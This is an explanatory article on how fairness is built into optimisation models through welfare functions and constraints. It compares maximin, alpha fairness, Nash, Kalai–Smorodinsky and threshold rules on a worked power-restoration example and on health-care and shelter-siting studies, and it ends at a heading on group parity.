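# Fairness in optimisation models: objectives, constraints, trade-offs and what the mathematics leaves out

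## Optimisation models and where fairness enters them

An optimisation model describes a decision mathematically as a set of options and a way of scoring them, and a computer searches for the option with the best score. Airlines, railways and online retailers depend on such models to run at their present scale, and public bodies use them to place shelters and share out scarce medical treatment. Researchers on fairness in optimisation study who gains and who waits when someone adopts the best-scoring option, and how a modeller can express a view about the right distribution mathematically.

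Operational research, the field that builds these models, took its modern form in Britain during the Second World War, when scientists worked on how to operate early radar. After the war it spread to factories, mines and above all transport. Its models typically minimise a total cost or maximise a total benefit, and a correct solution can still be bad for some people. John Hooker gives examples in the fairness section of Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues' *Operational Research* (2023), an encyclopedic survey of the field. The most economically efficient allocation of donated organs can leave patients with certain conditions waiting far longer than others. Earthquake shelters placed to minimise the average distance to residents can be a long way from people in thinly populated areas. Traffic lights that maximise throughput can keep a driver on a side street waiting indefinitely.

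### The parts of a model

An optimisation model is prescriptive, meaning that it recommends a decision by finding the best option within stated limits. The decision, x, is whatever the decision-maker controls, such as crew hours or the size of a loan. Constraints are conditions that every permitted decision must meet. The objective is the quantity that the model maximises or minimises. To account for fairness, the model also needs a utility for each party, which is a number that measures how well a decision serves that person or group.

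*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) gives a small medical example. A hospital has a budget B, and treating patient i costs cᵢ. The hospital sets xᵢ to 1 if it treats the patient and 0 otherwise. Without treatment, the patient can expect aᵢ quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by health), and treatment adds bᵢ. The patient's utility is therefore uᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢxᵢ, and the only constraint is that the total cost of treatment cannot exceed B.

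That describes the situation completely, but to decide whom to treat, the hospital also needs a way to compare whole lists of utilities. For example, (10, 2) has the higher total, but the worse-off patient does better under (6, 5). A social welfare function, W, settles such comparisons by combining everyone's utilities into a single score.

### Predicting and deciding

Much of the public argument about unfair algorithms concerns models that only predict. Machine learning in its most familiar form estimates an unknown quantity from known ones, such as whether a borrower will repay. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, use mortgage lending to distinguish prediction from decision. In the prediction step, the bank trains a model on past loans, aiming only for accuracy, to estimate each applicant's probability of repayment. In the decision step, it chooses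 how much to lend each applicant, from nothing to the full sum requested, within its budget and risk tolerance. One simple utility for the applicant is the probability of repayment multiplied by the size of the loan.

Suppose a bank can afford one more loan, and the candidates are a well-off applicant with a 90% chance of repaying and a poor one with an 85% chance. Two banks could agree on both probabilities and still lend to different people, because one maximises expected repayment and the other gives extra weight to applicants who have less. Prediction and decision can also be combined. Chen and Hooker describe training a model to minimise its prediction error minus a multiple of social welfare, so its output is already a decision.

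This is why De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, treat fairness as a property of the decisions that algorithms make or inform. One of their cases is Amazon's choice of where in the United States to offer free same-day delivery. The company gave priority to postcodes with many members of Prime, its subscription service. This left out predominantly black neighbourhoods, some of them surrounded by neighbourhoods that got the service. A perfectly accurate count of Prime members would have produced the same map. Bad predictions do cause unfair decisions, but better predictions do not correct the wrong objective.

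### Two places for fairness

Chen and Hooker's guide puts every model it covers into one generic form:

maximise W(u), where u = U(x) and x is feasible.

U converts a decision x into utilities, and x is "feasible" if it meets all the constraints. If W is the sum of the utilities, the answer is the utilitarian solution, which has the largest total utility regardless of how it is distributed. A different view of what makes a distribution good requires a different W.

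Fairness can instead enter as a constraint. The modeller keeps some other goal, f(x), such as profit or total output, and requires the distribution to reach a minimum score:

maximise f(x), where W(u) ≥ L, u = U(x) and x is feasible.

Every improvement in the distribution adds value when fairness is part of the objective, but a fairness constraint only sets a minimum score, L. The solution must reach L whatever the effect on the objective, and improvements beyond L add no value.

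Suppose a storm has cut power in three districts, A, B and C, and the power company has 11 crew-hours to divide among them. Each district has more homes without power than the crew could reconnect in that time. One crew-hour reconnects 300 homes in A, 200 in B and 100 in C. If x_A, x_B and x_C are the hours spent in each district, the utilities in hundreds of homes are 3x_A, 2x_B and x_C, and the hours must add up to no more than 11. Maximising total reconnections sends the crew to A for the whole shift, because each hour moved to B would lose 100 homes and each hour moved to C would lose 200. The resulting utilities are (33, 0, 0), or 3,300 homes reconnected in A and none elsewhere. B would get nothing even if an hour there reconnected 299 homes, because as long as A's rate is the highest, the size of its lead doesn't affect where the crew goes.

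If a floor requires each district to get at least 300 homes back, meeting it takes one hour in A, one and a half in B and three in C. The remaining five and a half hours go to A, and the result is (19.5, 3, 3) in hundreds of homes, a total of 2,550. Each increase of 100 homes in the floor lowers the total by 250.

In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) solved a much fuller version on a simulated test grid with six broken lines and a 24-hour horizon. The least-cost plan left one area dark for 17 hours. That area had low demand and no generators of its own, so reconnecting it early would have gained little in total. A plan that maximised service to the worst-served point on the grid cut the blackout to 10 hours. It served 5.8% less electricity overall, and the cost rose by 52% because the model puts a high price on every unit of unmet demand.

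They also swapped the roles, putting fairness in the objective and capping cost as the constraint. Caps of 25%, 40% and 50% above the minimum cost all led to the same compromise plan. It cost 8.6% more than the cheapest plan and gave the worst-served point the equivalent of 10 hours of full supply in the day, compared with 7 under the cheapest plan and 14 under the plan that put that point first.

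Choosing W is usually harder than computing these answers. If the original constraints are linear, 11 of the 19 fairness criteria in Chen and Hooker's guide lead to linear programmes, which standard software solves easily. Only one criterion leads to a problem that the software might fail to solve.

### Is anything wrong with sending every hour to A?

Power companies do something similar. The US Department of Energy's *Restoration Process Step by Step* (2018) lists the usual order after a storm: power plants, high-voltage lines, substations, then essential services such as hospitals, police and water, and then the repairs that restore service to the most customers. The utility United Illuminating describes the same rule for ordinary customers in *How We Restore*: it restores as many as possible in as little time as possible.

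There is a good argument for this. A home without power is as badly off in A as in C, so taking an hour from A to give it to C leaves 300 households without power for the sake of 100 who were no worse off. That is hard to call fair if households are what matter. The complaint on behalf of C has to be about the district. Perhaps its residents depend on the same shops and clinics, so that losing power everywhere in the district does more harm than the separate household losses added together. Or perhaps the trouble is that a household in C had no chance of reconnection while one in A had a good chance. Hooker's survey section allows the parties in a model to be individuals, groups or regions, and in the storm example that choice greatly affects what counts as fair, before anyone has picked a formula.

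A defender of (33, 0, 0) can also argue that luck evens out. If each district is equally likely to be the quick one in the next storm, each can expect 1,100 reconnections per storm under the total-maximising rule, against 600 under a rule that always reconnects equal numbers, so every district should prefer the first rule. But the same districts tend to be quick in every storm, because what makes them quick (dense housing, a position near the main lines) mostly doesn't change. Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems*, warn that minimising total outage time can make dispersed or underserved communities wait disproportionately long.

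Evidence from real storms fits that worry. Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023), in *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, studied eight Atlantic hurricanes and found that more vulnerable communities waited longer for power, even after allowing for how hard the storm hit them. Their article for The Conversation, *Power outages leave poor communities in the dark longer*, reports that each one-decile drop in socioeconomic status went with an outage 6.1% longer on average, about 170 minutes. A satellite study, *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, found that places with larger minority populations and more people with limited English lost more of their night-time light in 29 of 30 hurricanes. These findings do not prove that the restoration rule is the cause, since older equipment or poorer access could produce the same pattern, but they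 make it difficult to believe that the longest waits rotate among communities.

### The moral principles behind the formulas

Choosing a W means taking a position in a long-standing debate about distributive justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* illustrates this with interest rates. Economists can estimate how a rise would affect inflation and jobs, but advice to raise rates also requires a view about which matters more. An engineer who recommends (33, 0, 0) is making the same kind of value judgement, however technical the recommendation looks.

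Utilitarians hold that the best distribution is the one with the greatest total welfare. In the storm example, the number of homes reconnected is only a proxy for welfare, so a utilitarian need not maximise it. If reconnecting the first hundred homes in a dark district does more good than reconnecting the last hundred in A, say because neighbours can get warm in the first homes reconnected, a utilitarian may well assign some hours to B and C.

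Strict egalitarians want everyone to have the same level of goods because they regard people as moral equals. The most equal plan that uses every crew-hour is (6, 6, 6), but equality alone cannot rank it above (0, 0, 0), where the crew does no work. The most common objection to strict equality is that everyone can be better off under some unequal distribution. The Pigou–Dalton condition is a milder mathematical version of the egalitarian view. Under this condition, moving utility from a better-off party to a worse-off one, without making the giver the poorer of the two, must never lower the score. The condition does not settle the storm example, because A gives up 300 homes and C receives only 100.

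On the priority view, a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, and gaps between people don't matter in themselves. The leaky transfer can then be worth making, depending on how much is lost. Alpha fairness is a family of welfare functions with a parameter that controls how much leakage to accept.

John Rawls's difference principle, proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires social and economic inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". Modellers usually translate this as maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. This omits the priority Rawls gives to equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity over the difference principle. It also omits the scope of his principles, which the encyclopedia entry *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* explains is the basic structure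 of society, its constitution and main institutions taken together. Edgren (1995), in *On the relevance of John Rawls's theory of justice to welfare economics*, accuses mainstream economists of misusing Rawls by turning the difference principle into a test for individual allocations of resources.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) distinguishes maximin from the difference principle, which it treats as maximin in one particular setting, under particular conditions. However, *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that Rawls's principles should apply at smaller scales too, because a society cannot live up to them if only governments follow them. This argument seems stronger for a utility's standing policy, which shapes the response to every storm for decades, than for one 11-hour shift. Either way, a modeller who uses maximin for repair crews needs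 to justify it for that use, and citing Rawls is not enough.

Sufficientarians care that everyone has enough, and think that equality above that point has no moral value of its own. The floor of 300 homes per district is a sufficiency rule. Reconnecting hospitals and water systems before considering customer numbers is roughly one too, so the ordinary restoration plan already combines two principles by first securing enough for everyone and then maximising the total.

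### Three fields, one question

Welfare economists studied fairness before operational researchers did, and have long used social welfare functions to judge distributions of benefits and harms. The Pigou–Dalton condition dates from 1920, and John Nash's solution for dividing gains between bargainers, which is also a fairness formula, dates from 1950. Operational researchers came to fairness through practical problems such as sharing bandwidth among network users or siting shelters, and Hooker still calls fairness modelling a relatively recent programme in their field.

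Machine learning researchers took up fairness because of evidence that automated decisions disadvantaged particular groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that computer scientists have set most of the agenda in this work. Their usual method is to minimise prediction losses while limiting the difference between groups in some rate, such as the approval rate. This treats fairness as a constraint, but the constraint only compares rates and ignores how much a loan or a refusal matters to the person who gets it. Chen and Hooker want machine learning researchers to account for this by adopting welfare functions.

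*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with systems that make a long series of decisions affecting many participants. It treats each participant's expected long-run reward as a utility and maximises a social welfare function, borrowed from welfare economics, of all these utilities.

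## Fairness written into the objective

Each formula below replaces the total number of reconnections in the storm example with another social welfare function and leaves the rest of the model alone. The crew still has 11 hours, so the utilities of districts A, B and C, in hundreds of homes, have to satisfy

u_A/3 + u_B/2 + u_C ≤ 11,

because a hundred homes take a third of an hour in A, half an hour in B and a full hour in C.

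Most of the formulas come from the guide by Chen and Hooker, who also put each one into a form that a solver (the software that searches for the best decision) can handle. The easiest form to solve is a linear programme, in which the objective and the constraints use only weighted sums of the variables. A mixed-integer programme also contains variables that must be whole numbers, usually 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no choice. These programmes are harder, though modern solvers can solve most of them.

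### The transfer test

Economists often check a welfare function against the Pigou–Dalton condition, which requires that a transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off one not lower the score. Going from (33, 0, 0) to (32, 1, 0) is such a transfer. It leaves the plain sum unchanged, so the sum meets this condition but fails a stricter version that requires the score to rise.

Some reasonable-looking formulas fail even the lenient version. The McLoone index, used in debates about school funding, compares the total utility of everyone at or below the median with what they would have if they all had the median. For (2, 4, 10) it is 6/8, or 0.75. Moving 2 units from the richest party to the middle one gives (2, 6, 8) and lowers the index to 8/12, or 0.67. The transfer narrows the gap between the top two parties but leaves the poorest further below the median. The economists Chateauneuf and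 Moyes used cases like this to argue for a weaker test, based on transfers that take equal amounts from everyone at or above some level and give equal amounts to everyone at or below a lower one. The McLoone index passes this test.

Both tests apply only to transfers in which nothing is lost. Every transfer in the storm loses something, so a formula can pass either test and still lead to almost any decision about the crew.

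### Measuring inequality

The range is the gap between the highest and the lowest utility. Chen and Hooker divide it by the average, ū, and put a minus sign in front because the model maximises:

W(u) = −(u_max − u_min)/ū.

The Gini coefficient, the standard statistic for income inequality, uses the gaps between all pairs of parties instead of just the two extremes:

G(u) = Σ|uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n²ū),

where n is the number of parties and the sum runs over every i and j. It is 0 under perfect equality and 0.67 for (33, 0, 0), the highest value possible with three parties.

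Neither formula is linear, but both become linear after two standard steps. To remove the division, the modeller rescales the problem so that the average utility is 1, solves it, and scales the solution back. To remove each absolute value, the modeller replaces it with a variable that must be at least uᵢ − uⱼ and at least uⱼ − uᵢ. Minimising pushes this variable down until it equals the absolute value.

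An inequality measure alone cannot rank one equal plan above another, so modellers usually combine it with the total, for instance by maximising total utility while capping inequality. With a cap of 1,100 homes on the range, the best plan for the storm is (12, 12, 1). Raising A adds the most homes per hour until A is 1,100 above the lowest district. Raising B then adds the most until B reaches the same limit, and the remaining hours go to raising all three together. A cap of 1,500 gives (15, 12, 0), because the hours run out before B reaches its limit.

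Hooker, Elçi and Zhang proved in *Optimal solutions with bounded inequality* that this bunching is general. Maximising total utility under a resource limit and a cap on either the range or the Gini coefficient produces only two or three levels of utility, and if there are three, everyone on the lowest gets nothing. They suggest that this may partly explain why many societies have two or three main classes. That seems a stretch, since nobody sets a society's incomes by maximising a total under a Gini cap. For modellers, though, the result is a useful warning that a cap on inequality can sort people into a favoured group and a neglected one.

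The cap can also leave the worst-off with less than they would get under another plan with the same measured inequality. The plan (11, 7.3, 3.7), which is the Nash solution, has a range of 733 homes. Among plans with that range, (10, 10, 2.7) has the largest total. It reconnects 67 more homes overall than the Nash solution, but 100 fewer for C.

Sundar, Deka and Bent (2025) propose a smoother cap, which they call epsilon-fairness. For n parties, the sum of the utilities is at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squares, with equality only when all the utilities are equal. Their constraint sets how close the sum must come to this maximum. Because the constraint is curved, the best plan no longer has to bunch districts at the same level. Solvers can also handle this type of constraint without the original problem becoming harder. They tested it on the operation of a damaged power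 transmission network.

The choice of measure can also change the decision. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) examine eight common measures of spread, including the range, the standard deviation and the sum of all pairwise gaps. With more than three parties, only two pairs among the eight are equivalent, so the list contains six different measures. Tsang and Shehadeh also show that every measure in a broad class is the worst case over some set of weightings of the sorted outcomes. A modeller can therefore use one solution method for the whole class and compare measures without writing a new programme for each.

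None of this fixes the main weakness of spread measures, which is that they ignore how well off anyone is. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, point out that such a measure can score a redistribution among millionaires as highly as one that helps the very poor.

### Putting the worst-off first

Maximin scores a distribution by its lowest utility:

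W(u) = min uᵢ.

The problem can be solved as a linear programme that maximises a new variable, w, subject to w ≤ uᵢ for every party. With a single budget, such as the crew's hours, every party gets the same utility, which equals the budget divided by the total amount needed to give each party one unit. Here that is 11/(1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 6. The crew spends two hours in A, three in B and six in C, and reconnects 1,800 homes.

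Maximin works badly when helping one party takes far more resources than helping the others. Suppose a landslide has blocked the road to C, so that an hour there reconnects only 10 homes. The maximin plan then spends more than ten of the eleven hours in C, and each district gets about 102 homes. Capping the hours in C doesn't solve the problem. With a cap of two hours, C can get at most 20 homes, so every plan that gives all three districts at least 20 homes ties for the best score, even if it leaves nearly nine hours unused.

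Leximax fixes the waste. The solver maximises the lowest utility, holds that party at the value it found, maximises the lowest of the rest, and continues up the list. In the landslide case, it gives C its 20 homes and then splits the other nine hours so that A and B get 1,080 each. Each step is a linear programme, but when several parties tie for lowest, the modeller has to try every way of breaking the tie to be sure of the right answer. Another version needs only one optimisation, but Chen and Hooker call it impractical because its coefficients are so large. In the original storm, leximax also gives (6, 6, 6), because it puts idle hours to use but still gives up total benefit for equality.

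Both rules have been used for decades, first to share network bandwidth among services. Chen and Hooker list more recent cases, such as an algorithm that assigns reviewers to scientific papers so that the worst-served paper gets the best reviews possible.

An obvious compromise is a weighted average of the total and the minimum:

W(u) = (1 − λ)Σuᵢ + λ min uᵢ,

with λ between 0 and 1. It stays linear, and on the storm that is the trouble. Starting from (33, 0, 0), every hundred homes guaranteed to all three districts lowers the total by 250. That rate never changes, so either no guarantee is worth its price or the largest possible one is. The plan stays at (33, 0, 0) until λ reaches about 0.71 and then jumps to (6, 6, 6).

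Combining the total with the Gini coefficient is no more transparent. Chen and Hooker discuss a formula by Eisenhandler and Tzur that multiplies total utility by 1 − G. In the storm example, (6, 6, 6) scores highest with 18, but (13.2, 13.2, 0), which leaves C dark, scores 17.6. It is hard to imagine anyone thinking these two plans are nearly equally good.

### Alpha fairness

Alpha fairness avoids the jump by making each extra unit of utility count for less the more a party already has. The formula is

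W(u) = Σuᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1.

The alpha-fairness objective equals the plain total at α = 0 and approaches maximin as α grows. For α above 0 it is nonlinear and can't be rewritten in linear form, but it is concave, so with linear constraints any solution that can't be improved by a small change is the best one overall. Standard methods can therefore solve reasonably large problems without reformulating them.

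In the best plan for the storm example, an extra minute of crew time must raise the score by the same amount in every district, since otherwise the company could raise the score by moving the crew. An hour in district i adds aᵢ units of utility, where a is 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and each extra unit adds 1/uᵢ^α to the score. Setting aᵢ/uᵢ^α equal across districts makes uᵢ proportional to aᵢ^(1/α). The utilities are therefore in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1 for α = 0.5, 3 : 2 : 1 for α = 1, and about 1.73 : 1.41 : 1 for α = 2. Scaling them to use 11 hours gives (16.5, 7.3, 1.8) for α = 0.5, (11, 7.3, 3.7) for α = 1, and (8.3, 6.8, 4.8) for α = 2.

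Alpha also sets how much leakage the formula allows. A gain of one unit for party i makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units by a better-off party j. If j has twice as much as i, j can lose two units for each unit i gains at α = 1, and four at α = 2. That number is above 1 whenever α is positive, which is why alpha fairness passes the Pigou–Dalton test. But alpha has no meaning outside the formula, and it is hard to see why a power company should choose 2 over 1.5.

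*Fair allocation strategies for opioid settlements* applies the formula to dividing legal settlement money among counties. It rejects the Gini coefficient and the Hoover index (the share of total utility that would have to change hands to make everyone equal). The aim was to give weight to disadvantaged counties rather than to equalise utilities, and equality alone would not have persuaded every county to sign the agreement.

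### The Nash solution and what its axioms exclude

The solution at α = 1 has a history of its own. Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the utilities, which is the rule behind Nash's bargaining solution. If the parties would fall back on utilities d₁, d₂ and so on when talks fail, the formula is

W(u) = (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…(uₙ − dₙ).

Engineers call this proportional fairness and use it for bandwidth and traffic signals. In the storm it gives every district the same crew time, three hours and forty minutes, regardless of how much the crew can do there. Some people will find this a natural idea of fairness, though it is a curious one, since it equalises the input and lets the results differ.

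Nash derived his solution from axioms, one of which makes it an odd choice for judging fairness. That axiom requires the ranking of distributions to stay the same when someone rescales each party's utility separately, multiplying it by a positive number and adding any constant. Suppose the distributions are (2, 10) and (4, 4), with defaults of zero. The products are 20 and 16, so (2, 10) ranks higher. Multiplying the first party's utility by 10 gives (20, 10) and (40, 4), with products of 200 and 160, so the ranking is unchanged. But the first party is worse off than the second in (2, 10) and better off in (20, 10). The ranking therefore cannot depend on which party is worse off.

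Chen and Hooker object that the axiom arguably rules out the comparisons between people that a judgement of fairness requires. A modeller who decides that the utilities are comparable can still use the product, but then needs a justification for α = 1 other than Nash's proof.

Other theorists, including Harsanyi, Rubinstein and Binmore, showed that certain rational bargaining procedures lead to Nash's solution or close to it. The outcome depends on the default, which is what each district gets if they fail to agree. Suppose that the crew would then spend six hours in A and go home, so the default is (18, 0, 0). The Nash solution splits the other five hours equally and gives (23, 3.3, 1.7), so A keeps the full benefit of its six hours. Rational bargaining therefore carries an unfair default into the agreement.

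Some very unequal distributions also have the same product as equal ones. The distributions (10, 10), (1, 100) and (0.01, 10,000) all have a product of 100, so the objective ranks them equally. When α is above 1, there is a limit to how far the poorer party can fall, but not to how much the richer one can have. At α = 2, a distribution as good as (10, 10) must leave the poorer party with more than 5. Chen and Hooker count this unlimited gap as an anomaly for every α from 1 upwards. It disappears below 1, but then one party can end up with nothing. At α = 0.5, for example, (10, 10) ties with (0, 40), which α = 1 would never allow if an alternative left both parties with something. In the storm the anomaly hardly matters, because the crew's hours limit what A could gain from C's losses.

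### Kalai–Smorodinsky: equal shares of the best case

In 1975 Kalai and Smorodinsky suggested a different solution to the bargaining problem. For each party, find the most it could get if the others didn't matter, u_max. Then give every party the same fraction, β, of the distance from its default to that best case, and make β as large as possible:

maximise β, where u = (1 − β)d + βu_max and u is feasible.

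This is a linear programme once the best cases are known, and finding each one takes one further optimisation. In the storm, with defaults of zero, the best cases are 33, 22 and 11. The largest feasible β is one third, so the result is (11, 7.3, 3.7), the same as the Nash solution.

The two rules give different results if only 1,200 homes in A have lost power. Nash's solution reconnects 1,100 of them, so the new limit doesn't change it. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A's best case falls from 33 to 12, β rises to 11/26, or 42%, and the result is (5.1, 9.3, 4.7). A gets less than half of what it got before, although the old plan is still feasible. A defender of Kalai–Smorodinsky can reply that the Nash plan reconnects 92% of the dark homes in A while B gets only a third of what it could have had.

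According to Chen and Hooker's guide, the rule is monotonic, meaning that no party loses when more options become available. This claim is too broad. In the storm example, restoring A's full set of homes adds options, but B drops from 9.3 to 7.3 and C from 4.7 to 3.7. The property does hold when the new options leave everyone's best case unchanged.

The more serious objection is that the rule favours people with more potential to gain. Chen and Hooker imagine a health service using it to give people with colds the same fraction of their possible health as patients with kidney failure. The rule fails both transfer tests, because any distribution off the fixed proportions counts as worse, including more equal ones. It has no parameter to adjust, and its axioms also exclude comparisons between people. It can also leave everyone with nothing. If C's repair took the whole shift and restored nothing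 until it was finished, no plan could help C along with the others, so the only feasible β would be zero and the crew would stay at the depot. Leximax would instead leave C with nothing and reconnect 1,320 homes in each of A and B.

The rule makes more sense for negotiations in which both sides accept equal relative concessions as fair, such as wage talks.

### Threshold rules

Alan Williams and Richard Cookson suggested in 2000 that a decision-maker could use maximin for some distributions and the total for others, and switch at a chosen gap, Δ. Their utility-threshold rule for two people is

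W(u) = 2 min(u₁, u₂) + Δ if the gap between u₁ and u₂ is less than Δ, and u₁ + u₂ otherwise.

The extra Δ makes the two parts meet, so that the score doesn't jump at the boundary. Hooker and Williams later extended the rule to n people:

W(u) = (n − 1)Δ + Σ max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min).

Parties within Δ of the lowest level count as if they were at that level, and parties above that range count at their own level, apart from the constant. When Δ = 0 the objective is the plain total, and when Δ is very large it is maximin. The model can be solved as a mixed-integer programme with one 0–1 variable per party, which records whether that party is more than Δ above the lowest. The programme also needs an upper limit on the gap between any two parties.

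In the storm, (33, 0, 0) scores 33 + Δ and (6, 6, 6) scores 18 + 2Δ. No allocation in between scores higher than both, so the plan sends every hour to A while Δ is below 15 and jumps to equality once Δ is above it. The threshold is 15 because equality serves 1,500 fewer homes. Δ is easier to explain to a manager than alpha because it has the same units as utility, but in this example it only switches the plan between two extremes.

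Among the parties within Δ of the lowest, only the lowest affects the score. With Δ = 3, the distributions (0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3) both score 6. The rule also fails the Pigou–Dalton test with three or more parties. With the same Δ, moving one unit from the third party to the second in (0, 2, 5) gives (0, 3, 4) and lowers the score from 8 to 7. The rule passes the Chateauneuf–Moyes test.

The equity-threshold rule switches the other way, using the total until the gap becomes too large. Chen and Hooker's version for n people simplifies to

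W(u) = Σ min(uᵢ, u_min + Δ),

so utility more than Δ above the lowest adds nothing. It passes both transfer tests and is a linear programme. In the storm it changes gradually, from (9, 9, 3.5) at Δ = 5.5 to (12, 12, 1) at Δ = 11 and (15, 12, 0) at Δ = 15. These are exactly the plans that maximise the total when Δ is a cap on the range, with the same bunching. It also has a blind spot at the top. With Δ = 3, (0, 3, 10) scores no more than (0, 3, 3), and the seven extra units might as well not exist.

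Chen and Hooker recommend the utility threshold when fairness comes first, as in health care, and the equity threshold when efficiency comes first, as in traffic management and disaster recovery. The table lists the storm solutions.

| Rule | Solver form | A, B, C (hundreds of homes) | Total homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | Linear | 33, 0, 0 | 3,300 |
| Total, range capped at 11 | Linear | 12, 12, 1 | 2,500 |
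| Maximin and leximax | Linear (a sequence for leximax) | 6, 6, 6 | 1,800 |
| Alpha fairness, α = 0.5 | Nonlinear, concave | 16.5, 7.3, 1.8 | 2,567 |
| Nash (α = 1) | Nonlinear, concave | 11, 7.3, 3.7 | 2,200 |
| Alpha fairness, α = 2 | Nonlinear, concave | 8.3, 6.8, 4.8 | 1,997 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Linear | 11, 7.3, 3.7 | 2,200 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, 1,200 homes out in A | Linear | 5.1, 9.3, 4.7 | 1,904 |
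| Utility threshold, Δ below 15 | Mixed-integer | 33, 0, 0 | 3,300 |
| Utility threshold, Δ above 15 | Mixed-integer | 6, 6, 6 | 1,800 |
| Equity threshold, Δ = 11 | Linear | 12, 12, 1 | 2,500 |

### Looking past the very worst-off

The utility-threshold rule is built on maximin, so the fairness part of its formula depends only on how the worst-off party fares. This is a serious problem when one party stays near the bottom whatever the decision-maker does. The model gives that party what little it can, and after that the fairness part has almost no influence on who else gets help.

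McElfresh and Dickerson tried to fix this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors with one another. Their rule combines total utility with leximax and requires a priority order among patients, set in advance. Chen and Hooker show that the rule's score can fall abruptly even when one patient gains and nobody loses. With Δ = 5, the distribution (0, 0, 5.1) scores 0.1, but (0, 0.1, 5.1) scores −4.8.

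Chen and Hooker's method needs no priority order. It first maximises the Hooker–Williams function to find the lowest utility, and fixes it. Then it maximises a second function, which gives extra weight to the next-lowest party as long as that party is within Δ of the lowest, and fixes that party's utility too. It repeats this step until the next party is more than Δ above the lowest, then sets the remaining utilities by maximising total utility. Each step is a mixed-integer programme.

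The result can still depend on how ties are broken. In the storm with Δ = 6, the first step gives (33, 0, 0), so B and C are tied. If the procedure fixes C first, the second step moves hours to B and ends at (24, 6, 0). If it fixes B first, helping C would take too much from A, and the plan stays at (33, 0, 0). A careful modeller would have to run the procedure both ways.

Chen and Hooker tested the method on a health service with 33 groups of patients who needed pacemakers, hip replacements, heart valves, bypass surgery, transplants or kidney dialysis. In the model, either everyone in a group receives treatment or no one does, and the budget is too small to treat every group. Utility is expected quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They warn that the cost and clinical data are outdated and that the results are not medical advice.

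The plan that maximises total QALYs funds every treatment except dialysis, which is expensive because it is ongoing, and yields an average of 7.54 QALYs per patient. Under the Hooker–Williams rule, most dialysis patients stay untreated until Δ reaches 5.6 years. At that point nearly all of them are funded at once, the double and triple bypass operations lose their funding, and the average falls to 7.06. Chen and Hooker (2021) note in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model* that the less seriously ill dialysis patients tend to be funded first, when the more seriously ill should be. At the largest values of Δ the average rises to 7.19, because the formula no longer distinguishes among most patients and a tie-breaking term picks the plan with the highest total.

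With the leximax method, dialysis patients first receive treatment when Δ is only 0.3, or less than four months of healthy life. When Δ is between 1 and 1.9, ten of the twelve dialysis groups receive treatment and the average is 7.23. Sicker dialysis patients generally qualify for treatment at lower values of Δ, but the group expected to live less than a year even with dialysis is not treated until Δ is 3.4. When Δ is above 13, every dialysis group receives treatment, no pacemaker group does, and the average is 5.94.

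Losing the pacemakers is awkward for the method because they are relatively cheap. Pacemaker patients are better off without treatment than anyone else in the model, so a strong enough priority for the worse-off eventually leaves them out. Chen and Hooker rightly see the leximax results as more sensitive to equity than the older ones. But a health minister who saw the results for Δ above 13 would probably choose a smaller Δ.

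Raising Δ doesn't always move the results in one direction either. When Chen and Hooker added a tie-breaking term, the average fell to 5.94 for Δ between 13.2 and 14.5 and then rose to 6.33. The later plans were better on both total utility and fairness, so they suggest discarding the earlier ones. Computing time was under half a second for almost every value of Δ.

A second test, which assigned 50 neighbourhoods to earthquake shelters, included the case of a party stuck at the bottom. A few neighbourhoods were so far from every possible site that their utility soon stopped improving as Δ increased. A maximin-based rule would have depended only on the most remote of these. The leximax method also shortened the journey for several other badly placed neighbourhoods, though it left the best placed somewhat worse off. It never took more than 18 seconds.

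### What each formula rewards

The formulas so far differ in who gets what when the crew's speeds are fixed. In *The Structure of Fair Solutions*, Elçi, Hooker and Zhang (2025) work out more generally what each formula's best solutions look like and prove their properties. They concentrate on formulas that combine fairness with efficiency. Their guidelines for choosing among these include whether a formula encourages the parties to cooperate or compete. Miller, in *A New Book, The Structure of Fair Solutions, Reshapes Optimization*, an account from Carnegie Mellon University, describes this as judging a model by its effects rather than its theoretical assumptions.

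In the storm example, suppose a new access road would double the crew's speed in C, from 100 homes an hour to 200. If the company maximises the total, the road changes nothing, because the crew still works fastest in A. Under maximin, the road raises every district from 600 reconnected homes to 825, so A and B have a reason to help pay for it. Under the Nash solution, C's reconnections double from 367 to 733, while those in A and B stay the same.

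Under alpha fairness, A and B may have reason to oppose or to welcome C's new road, depending on α. The crew time a district gets is proportional to aᵢ^(1/α − 1). When α is below 1, a district that becomes faster gets more crew time, which leaves less for the others. At α = 0.5, the road cuts the homes reconnected in A from 1,650 to 1,414 and in B from 733 to 629. When α is above 1, a district that becomes faster gets less crew time, which leaves more for the others. At α = 2, the road raises A from 834 to 957 and B from 681 to 781. At any α, C has more homes reconnected than before, so no district gains by letting its own lines decay.

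## Fairness as a constraint on groups

The formulas above need a utility for every party. A bank deciding on loan applications usually has only a probability that each applicant will repay and a choice between yes and no. Employers choosing whom to interview and phone companies choosing which customers to offer a discount to stay are in the same position. In these cases modellers usually define fairness as group parity, which requires a chosen rate, such as the approval rate or error rate, to be equal across social groups.

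### The cut-off without a constraint

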